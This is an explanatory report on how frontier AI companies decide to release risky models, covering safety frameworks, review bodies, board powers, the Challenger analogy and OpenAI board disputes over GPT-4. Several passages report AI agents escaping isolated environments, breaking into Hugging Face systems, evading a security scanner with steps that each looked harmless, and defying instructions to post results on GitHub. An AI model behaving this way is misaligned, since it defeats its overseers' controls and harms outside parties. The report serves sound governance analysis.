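# How boards and executives at frontier AI companies decide to release a risky model

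## Who decides on a release, and who can stop it

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, whose models run products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When one of these companies finishes training a model, someone has to decide whether to put it to use, for whom, and with what precautions. The decision becomes hard when the company's own tests or staff suggest that the model could do serious damage, either by itself or by helping someone else do it.

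OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three routes to such harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research beyond what people can supervise. A document like this, which links what a model can do to the safeguards it needs, is called a safety framework. The levels of dangerous ability that a company sets in it in advance are called capability thresholds.

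Laws in California and the European Union now require the largest developers to write down how they manage the risks of their models. A few executives still decide whether to release a model, with advice from staff and oversight from directors.

### From a trained model to a release

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that the company produces through training. To use the model, someone runs the weights on suitable computers. Each stage of deployment determines who may run them and on whose machines.

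OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. To move between stages, a model has to pass a safety review that also covers its safeguards, according to a news report in 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation from the internet. In internal deployment, employees use it for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large step up in risk. Before internal use begins, staff test whether the model gets around security restrictions, partly by replaying records of earlier work with Codex, the company's coding tool.

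A model can do harm before any customer has seen it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Companies can also pause internal use. In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI described one that knowingly got around a security scanner by taking a series of steps that each looked acceptable alone. The company paused internal deployment and rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions.

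In a limited release, only chosen partners or vetted users get access. OpenAI runs two such programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. Restricting access is itself a safeguard, because the argument for safety can then rest partly on who the users are. A general release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. OpenAI runs more tests beforehand, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. After release, it looks for abuse and acts against the accounts responsible.

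In all these cases the weights normally stay on computers that the company controls or rents. If someone discovers a danger, the company can tighten the filters, close accounts or stop further use by switching the model off, but it cannot undo what users have already done with the model.

Publishing a model's weights is the only form of release that a company cannot reverse. Anyone can then download the weights, run the model without monitoring, retrain it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and pass copies on. The company can delete the file from its own site, but it cannot recall the copies or force the people who hold them to install a fix. OpenAI treats publishing the weights as a new decision even for a model already in use. If publication makes the existing safety reports out of date, staff have to assess the model again, and their tests should allow for outsiders retraining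 it.

### One set of test results at OpenAI

In early August 2026, OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model, and found large advances in hacking skills. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of its two thresholds. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the process the company is supposed to follow after such results.

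The release decision starts with the people who run the evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They begin with automated tests and compare the scores with levels set beforehand. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they use a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best available tools. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out. The staff put the results into a Capabilities Report.

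Accounts from 2026 differ on who these people answer to. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which did this work, at the end of July. OpenAI denied it, according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article based on that report. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people are responsible for each subject, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team.

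The Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study, for instance by outside experts. OpenAI describes the finding as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". No score determines it automatically, and the group has considerable discretion. OpenAI gathered more evidence on Astra through August and announced in *Path to Astra*, on September 1, that it was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold.

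When a model is found to have crossed a threshold, staff write another report, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and how much risk would remain. Models at the lower threshold, "High", need adequate safeguards before deployment, and models at "Critical" also need them during development. The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports, considers what other companies have already released, and then recommends deployment, asks for more testing, or proposes stronger safeguards or a narrower release. It is instructed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk.

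The group only advises; OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders may also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. They appoint the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms.

The Safety and Security Committee ranks above OpenAI's executives. It is a committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and has four members, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. The committee gained more formal power in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments in return for not objecting. One commitment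 allows the committee to require safeguards, including halting a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had still not written this power into its framework. OpenAI was by then preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

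The committee has used its power to delay releases. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". Kolter added that the committee's requests for more data had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The commitment mostly concerns external deployment. The document refers to the Preparedness Framework for who judges what is acceptable, so the same chain of people decides under both frameworks. A breach can bring penalties in California, which makes the commitment firmer than a voluntary one.

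### The same results at other companies

Anthropic's process differs at the decision stage. Under the May 2025 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, staff likewise compile a report on what the model can do. The report goes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive responsible for applying the policy. They decide together whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. Before going ahead, they share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The policy gives the Trust no vote on a release, but the Trust can select and remove a share of the board that was designed to grow into a majority.

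Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer takes part in the release decision, while the corresponding group at OpenAI only makes recommendations. The difference may be smaller in practice, since the officer is also a senior member of Anthropic's management.

When a Google DeepMind model reaches a capability threshold, staff write an argument that its risks are acceptable, and an internal governance council must approve that argument before general release. Because Google owns Google DeepMind, Google's management and the board of its parent, Alphabet, have final authority.

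Under Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, a leadership team reads the risk assessment and then approves the release, asks for more tests or demands more safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman and holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him.

xAI said in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 that it intended to make individual staff members responsible for particular risks. Elon Musk founded the company, runs it and controls it, which in practice makes a contested release Musk's decision.

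### Advising, deciding, reversing, dismissing

Different people hold four distinct powers over a release, so "oversight" in a company's documents does not necessarily mean the power to veto it.

| Power | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| To advise on a release | Safety Advisory Group | Staff and outside experts who comment on the reports |
| To decide | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together |
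| To reverse the decision | The board; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The board, through its general authority over management |
| To dismiss the decider | The company's board, whose directors the nonprofit appoints and can remove | The board, part of which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects |

An adviser's influence depends on whether the decider listens. The power to reverse a decision is stronger, but its holder must learn of the problem in time to use it, and cannot undo a release once the weights are public. The need for timely information is a practical weakness at OpenAI. The members of its Safety and Security Committee are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. It is also not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures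 before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The committee's independence is another difficulty. Fortune (2025) reported that three of its four members also sit on the company's board, while Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board and has a right to observe the company's board meetings. Most of the people who could reverse a company decision on the nonprofit's behalf are therefore also directors of the company. OpenAI had agreed to name another nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring. As of September 2026, about a month before the deadline, it had not done so.

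Dismissing the chief executive is the least precise of these powers, because it changes who will make the next decision when the disputed model may already be in use. Employees and investors can also force a board to reverse a dismissal it had a clear legal right to make. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and had him back within days.

### Two legal forms

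The people who hold these powers also have legal duties, which depend on the type of company. From 2019 to 2025, OpenAI was a capped-profit company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and any profit above that cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the business. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, but the law gives them wide discretion in how they do so. OpenAI's charter is stricter on safety and security matters, where directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.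 It is unclear how much this rule covers because OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security matter.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Written rules are poor evidence of what happened on a given day. Sworn testimony is often the best source, because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie and the other side's lawyers can question them. Much of what is known about OpenAI's board comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit in the spring of 2026. But Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes the judge telling the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Lawyers asked about releases only where it helped their case. Many witnesses had also taken part in the quarrels they described, including the former directors who criticised Altman's honesty, according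 to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury found for Altman and that Musk announced an appeal, but the verdict does not establish which witness remembered a particular board meeting correctly.

Company documents are good evidence of what a company promised and when, and they matter most when the company later acts differently. They are weaker evidence of how the company reached a decision. OpenAI, for example, has committed to recording the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, but the company may shorten or redact what it publishes.

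Outside reviewers can check a company's account against logs and models that the public never sees. For example, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, conducted their own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. But reviewers depend on the company for access, and it has some influence over what they publish. OpenAI has written that it supports assessors in publishing detailed work "following confidentiality and accuracy review". Criticism from a reviewer therefore deserves particular weight when the company being criticised provided the access. If a reviewer doesn't mention something, there may be several reasons.

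Anonymous sources can reveal events that nobody will describe on the record. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI took a week to notice that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face. Readers cannot judge such sources' motives or how much they saw, so these reports are more credible when several people confirm them or when the company disputes only part of the story. Claims from advocacy groups need similar care. Not For Private Gain openly wants tighter control of OpenAI, but it cites the volume and page of the trial transcript for its quotation from Kolter, so anyone can check it.

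All four kinds of evidence overrepresent conflict. Suppose that a tester finds a serious flaw, the Safety Advisory Group agrees, and the chief executive holds the model back for three weeks while engineers fix it. Nobody resigns, sues or calls a reporter, and the system card lists the finished safeguard but not the argument that led to it. An employee who has doubts but keeps quiet leaves just as little evidence. The public cases are therefore a skewed sample, and counting them does not show how often objections succeed. For example, Kolter spoke publicly in November 2025 of his committee's ability to request delays, but its two requests came to light only through a lawsuit about something else, and the public record still does not show when or why it made them.

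## Five explanations of what decides a release

Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee twice requested a delay, but his testimony does not explain why OpenAI complied. The company may have complied because its review process worked, because of the committee's formal power over releases, or because no competitor was close to launching. People who have run AI companies, worked in them, sat on their boards or studied disasters elsewhere disagree about what usually decides a release. They offer five main explanations: structured review, competition, the chief executive's candour, routine, and legal control.

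### Structured review and gradual release

Company leaders say they base release decisions on evidence, because they have built a process that forces them to look at it. When OpenAI introduced its first Preparedness Framework in 2023, Aleksander Madry, who led the team responsible for it, said the team would report monthly to an internal advisory group, according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said its board committee could delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved". On this view, a release goes ahead once the safeguards match the measured risk, and a delay means that someone in the review process found that they fell short.

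Tests before release cannot find every problem. OpenAI's answer is iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, watching how people use it, and improving the safeguards before releasing the next one. The argument in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* assumes that each model will be only somewhat more capable than the last. If so, the failures of current models are a fair guide to those of later ones, and a company that moves in small steps can find them while they are still minor. The public also gets time to adapt. Under these conditions, OpenAI wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". But if a single model leapt to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, the lessons of earlier models might not apply to it.

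An early example is GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI had trained four sizes of the model, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights), and published them from smallest to largest over nine months. Staff worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

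OpenAI used the time between releases to gather evidence. Researchers at Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceived people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model. OpenAI's staff watched online forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They saw some talk of misuse, which they attributed to the press coverage, but few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. This helped persuade the company to publish the largest version.

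The evidence was mostly about amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe. The delay also did little to limit who could get such a model, since students at Brown University had published a similar one before the last release, partly to show that it could be done.

In a later post on safety, OpenAI presented the GPT-2 release as a case of "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AGI to arrive in one leap. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who helped plan the release, rejected this. Brundage said that none of the caution had rested on that expectation, and that the company had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. The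 reasons given in the 2019 report, which he co-wrote, fit this account. He was more concerned that if a company comes to see its past caution as a mistake, the burden of proof will fall on staff who want to hold back the next model, and they will need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers".

OpenAI has better evidence for gradual release from later models. In June 2020 it began giving developers access through an online interface, and it later wrote that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. The long-running model whose internal use OpenAI paused in 2026 is a stronger case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a task in which staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit them to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent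 an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment and then submitted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up in that situation, and OpenAI's tests had not covered such behaviour. Engineers turned the failures into new tests, replayed some of the earlier work with new safeguards, and restored limited access once the safeguards missed only minor misbehaviour.

The episode is good evidence for starting with a small, closely watched group of users, but weaker evidence for general release. Although OpenAI quickly closed the submission on GitHub, other participants had already seen it and used the model's method in their own entries.

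Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, but he doubted that OpenAI's models would always differ so little. Gradual release also depends on security. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

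### Competition and revenue

Many former safety staff think that companies decide based on launch dates and competition with rivals, whatever the review finds. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, left in 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Nolan reported in Fortune that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, OpenAI had never given it the 20% of the company's computing power it had promised. These accounts are evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but they don't show that it released any particular model too early.

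Competition can push even executives who take the danger seriously to release a risky model. If they think they are more careful than their competitors, they can tell themselves that losing the lead would make the world less safe, so a delay would reduce safety as well as cost money. Once a rival has released a comparable model, they can add that holding theirs back would prevent little harm. Each company can reason this way about the others, so they all release sooner than they would without competitors.

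OpenAI's safety framework allows for this reasoning. Under the April 2025 version, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as The Decoder reported. This rule could be sensible, because the danger a company adds depends on what is already available, but it also allows the least careful competitor to lower the standard for others.

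Altman denies that competition has this effect. At the United Nations Security Council in September 2026, he said that being in a race was no reason for rash decisions. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," he added, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such delays are evidence against the competition view only if the company lost something by waiting. OpenAI kept to its schedule for GPT-2 in 2019 even after others had released larger models, but this is a poor test because it had not yet opened its models to outside developers and had little revenue from them to lose.

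### The chief executive's candour

Part-time directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reported that Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, called the chief executive a board's "main source of information about the company". In her view, directors cannot do their job unless they can trust that source. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it gave his lack of candour with directors as the reason.

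A chief executive can keep directors uninformed without telling an outright lie. The executive might report that a model went through testing but leave out the worst result, or describe a review as complete when one step remains. The executive might also tell the board about a release when it is too late to object. The directors keep their formal powers but do not know they have a reason to use them.

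At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from Toner and two former OpenAI executives, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Testimony about someone's general honesty does not explain a release without a particular fact that the directors lacked and that would have changed their decision.

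The Rogers Commission, a US presidential commission, made that kind of finding about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. The commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* concluded that the officials who approved the launch did not know about the recent trouble with the seals, or that engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, still opposed launching in the cold. If the officials had known everything, the commission wrote, it was "highly unlikely" that they would have gone ahead.

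### Routine

In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan says that in the archives she found people who had followed the rules. The commission's report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers" who broke them. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, calls the process that led to the accident the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly accept a departure from a safety standard until it no longer looks like one.

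Two O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of a shuttle booster, and under the original design hot gas was never supposed to damage them. When it first did, years before the Challenger launch, engineers studied the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and let the shuttle fly again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a second shuttle, called such a first decision a turning point because NASA had accepted a flaw that it could have eliminated.

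After that, engineers took new damage as evidence that the joint was behaving as expected. Each safe return made slightly worse damage acceptable on the next flight. The board compared this growing body of experience to an "elastic waistband".

Warnings continued, but they were easy to explain away. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes three kinds. Mixed signals came when a clean flight followed one with damage, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Weak signals came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. In January 1985, for example, a shuttle launched after three nights of record cold, and hot gas got past the first O-ring and reached the second. Engineers saw that they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but such weather seemed unlikely to return, so the work did not seem urgent. Routine signals were problems so frequent that they came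 to seem normal.

The pattern continued despite NASA's formal review. Before every flight, officials at four levels examined the risks, but those at the top relied on analysis from the engineers at the bottom. Each approval became part of the case for the next. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. People can report honestly and still leave their superiors unaware of how serious a problem is, because each level receives a shorter and more certain account of it.

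On the evening of January 27, the forecast was again for extreme cold. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), and 34 people at three sites discussed this by telephone for two and a half hours. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The engineers had no test data on cold seals, because nobody had thought the question urgent. They normally had to show that a flight was safe, but NASA's managers now expected them to show that it was unsafe, which they could not do. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, said later, "I had no data to quantify it."

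Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves. They then voted without the engineers and withdrew the advice against launching. When a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke.

Vaughan and the commission disagree about what people at NASA knew. Vaughan holds that everyone there knew about the damaged seals and that the problem was how they judged the risk. The commission established that two senior officials did not know about a formal launch restriction, imposed because of the seals, that Mulloy had waived six times in a row. Another manager, Stanley Reinartz, testified that he decided not to pass the engineers' concerns to his superiors the night before the launch. The two accounts are compatible if they apply to different periods. Vaughan's explains how the damage became acceptable over several years, while the failure to inform superiors helps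 explain the decision made that night.

In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart after a piece of foam struck its wing. The investigators found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes just as it had come to accept damaged seals. This supports Vaughan's account but doesn't independently confirm it, because she worked for the investigation and largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, according to the NASA history volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

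The security researcher Johann Rehberger has since applied the idea to AI, in an essay about companies that treat unreliable model outputs as if they were dependable. Simon Willison discussed the essay on his weblog. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) describe *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* as the first sustained application to frontier AI companies. They argue that commercial pressure puts the burden of proof on those who urge caution, and that companies take each release without a catastrophe as evidence that the next will be safe. Safety staff, product teams and executives also work with different information, and the companies largely define and enforce their own tests.

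Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no direct proof, since the full record of such a process usually appears only after a disaster. They also note that people at AI companies discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA's staff did before Challenger. Some of what happened before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face does resemble Vaughan's account. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to one of their tests but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On July 4 the agents brought down one of OpenAI's own servers. Engineers repaired it, and cyber testing resumed on July 7. One employee later said that related incidents had "been happening for a while". These facts do not show what the staff believed, and haste or overwork could have led to the same decisions.

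### Legal control

People who design special governance structures think the decision depends on who can legally stop a release and whose interests that person must serve. A director of an ordinary company who delays a profitable product has to answer to shareholders. If the director's legal duty is to a public mission instead, shareholders have weaker grounds for complaint. If people without shares appoint the directors, investors cannot simply replace those who block a release. OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are both based on this reasoning.

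The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain, is the rule that safety decisions must be based only on OpenAI's mission, because it excludes stockholders' financial interests. The concessions also require the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs.

Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director, tried to exercise this kind of control. In their Economist essay *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024), they recalled their cautious hope that OpenAI's structure could serve as a model for others. They thought that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI. "Unfortunately it didn’t work," they wrote. They concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments had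 to regulate.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after Altman's dismissal, published a reply the same week. According to Channel Futures, they cited a law firm's review that had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. That finding is relevant to why the board dismissed him, but not to the essay's general claim about profit.

The essay draws a broad conclusion from one company and one crisis, and its authors were on the losing side. Their experience also fits two explanations that call for different remedies: the board lacked information, in which case it might have succeeded with its own investigators, or too much money was at stake, in which case it would have failed even if fully informed. OODA Loop reported that Toner has also proposed outside auditors, so that companies are not "grading their own homework". Auditors would help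 with the lack of information, but their findings alone would not overcome the financial pressure.

### Observations that would tell them apart

Each explanation leads to different expectations about a contested release.

| What decides | Information | Objections | Written thresholds | Legal form | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured review | Reaches the decider in time | Lead to more tests, safeguards or a delay | Hold, and change only with new evidence of risk | Matters little | Add tests and mostly confirm the company's findings |
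| Competition | Reaches the decider, who goes ahead anyway | Fail when a rival or launch date is close | Loosen after rivals' releases | Gives way when enough money is at stake | Work if they bind all competitors |
| Candour | Reaches directors late, in part or from outsiders | Succeed if staff can reach the board directly | May fail without directors knowing | Gives directors powers they don't know they need | Work if reviewers report to the board |
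| Routine | Circulates widely, but people see the problem as normal | Fail for lack of proof | Stretch after each uneventful release | Matters little, since directors ratify staff judgments | Work if outsiders run their own tests |
| Legal control | Reaches directors who have a right to demand it | Succeed if they reach someone with a veto | Hold where a breach has legal consequences | Changes decisions about similar models | Work if courts or regulators enforce the structure |

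Dated records of what directors knew are the best test of the candour view. If directors had the worst test results when they approved the release, a lack of candour cannot explain their decision. If they did not have the results, the next step is to find out where the information stopped. An executive may have withheld it, or it may have disappeared in successive summaries, as Vaughan's account would predict. During Columbia's last flight, engineers gave a manager an analysis full of uncertainties, which were lost when the manager condensed it into a short spoken briefing.

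Competition and routine can lead to the same decision, so telling them apart depends on knowing what people thought they were doing. Messages suggest competition if executives weigh a known danger against a launch date, and routine if everyone sincerely describes the danger as minor or familiar. Both can also contribute to the same decision, since schedule pressure is part of Vaughan's own explanation.

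Another test is when companies change their written thresholds. Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether companies revise their safety policies after new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or after competitive events, which would suggest normalisation. But if a company loosens a rule the week after a rival's launch, competition explains the change at least as well. Better evidence for normalisation would be a company loosening a rule after a long run of uneventful releases, with no pressure from rivals and no new research on the risk.

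A company that delays a model after a dramatic failure may still be normalising smaller ones. NASA grounded the shuttle for months over faults that clearly threatened it, such as cracks in a fuel duct, but kept flying it with damaged seals. The most informative delay would be one over an ambiguous warning when waiting was expensive.

A good test of legal control would compare companies with different legal forms that faced similar results at about the same time, or a single company that faced similar results before and after changing its form. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 comes close to the second case, but its models became much more capable over the same period, and its competitors and the law changed too.

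## What OpenAI's board was told about GPT-4 and ChatGPT

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and could have stopped any release. Four episodes from those years help show whether its directors knew enough to use that power. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India before a joint safety panel had cleared it. Altman told the directors that the panel had given safety approvals, but one director found that it had not given all of them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling the outside directors. Altman also told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had exempted a new model from review, but the company's top lawyer denied that it had.

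Most of what is known comes from two journalistic investigations and a trial. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal published an account in March 2025, taken from her book about OpenAI. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz examined Altman's record for the New Yorker in April 2026. A month later, jurors in Musk's lawsuit heard testimony from Murati, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, among others. All three sources rely on the same few participants, so an episode that appears in each may still depend on one or two witnesses.

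### The Deployment Safety Board

The safety panel, called the Deployment Safety Board, was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and was building OpenAI's models into its own products, so the two companies needed a review that covered both. In a submission to the British government, Microsoft (2023) said the companies had set up the process in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. When a model reached one, the panel had to review it before its first release or "downstream deployment" (its use in another product). The review included finding out what the model could do. The companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

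Toner's testimony suggests that the reviews were less orderly than this description. In a deposition that Lopatto (2026) covered for The Verge, she said that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She thought the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Because the process was so loose, people could disagree in good faith about whether the panel had approved something.

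The directors did not sit in on these reviews. They relied largely on Altman's briefings to learn what the panel had decided.

### GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft gave some users in India a version of the chatbot it was building into its search engine, Bing, that ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The Deployment Safety Board had not approved the test. An independent director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting, according to Windows Central's report on Hagey's article. Altman had attended the meeting but had not mentioned the test.

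Farrow and Marantz identified the director as McCauley. In their account, quoted in thezvi's blog commentary *OpenAI #16*, an employee took McCauley aside as she was leaving and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the two journalists that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

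The employee's choice of word suggests that some staff already regarded the test as a violation. It is less clear what Altman knew or had agreed to. *OpenAI #12*, an earlier commentary by thezvi on Hagey's article, says that he allowed Microsoft to run the test. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reported that Microsoft ran it against OpenAI's advice and that OpenAI's leadership did not hear of it at the time. Someone at OpenAI must have known of the plan to advise against it. Both of Madhyamam's claims could be true if the advice came from staff who did not tell their superiors, but then Altman could not have allowed the test. Either Altman knew about the test before the board meeting and withheld it from the directors, or people below him knew and had not told him.

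Microsoft's account has changed. Fortune (2023) reported that people in India had apparently encountered the chatbot months before a conversation with a New York Times columnist made it notorious. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam. The statement to Semafor may have been accurate about how the tests began, because Microsoft could have replaced the older model with GPT-4 later, and users would have had no easy way to tell.

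Lopatto noted that Microsoft's lawyers kept asking witnesses at the trial to confirm that the company had not been present at the events they described. That helps distance Microsoft from what Altman told people inside OpenAI, but Microsoft ran the Indian test itself.

The test in India probably posed little direct danger, since Microsoft could switch the chatbot off at any time and OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. thezvi thinks the test may still have had permanent effects, because records of how the chatbot behaved under its code name, Sydney, ended up in the data used to train later models. This is hard to check because Microsoft's public launch in February 2023 produced far more writing about Sydney than the test had.

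As Microsoft described the rules, a downstream deployment such as the test in Bing needed a review once the model had reached a threshold. But the panel had no practical way to enforce its decisions against a partner that already had the model. If anyone had told the directors about the test, they could at least have demanded an explanation from Microsoft.

It is harder to tell why the board didn't know about the test. If Altman knew about it and understood that it broke the rules, his silence during a long briefing looks like concealment. Hilton's recollection also fits a failure of routine, in which people at OpenAI knew about the breach but didn't think it serious enough to report. In either case, the board had no reliable way to learn of broken rules and found out about this one by chance.

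### Three enhancements to GPT-4

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the records and learned that the safety board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account.

This is the best evidence from the period that the board received wrong information about safety. Toner doubted Altman's statement and could check it against documents, whereas the dispute about India is about what he did not say. She also did not have to wait for an employee to approach her. But she had to know what to ask for, and a part-time director cannot verify every statement in a briefing.

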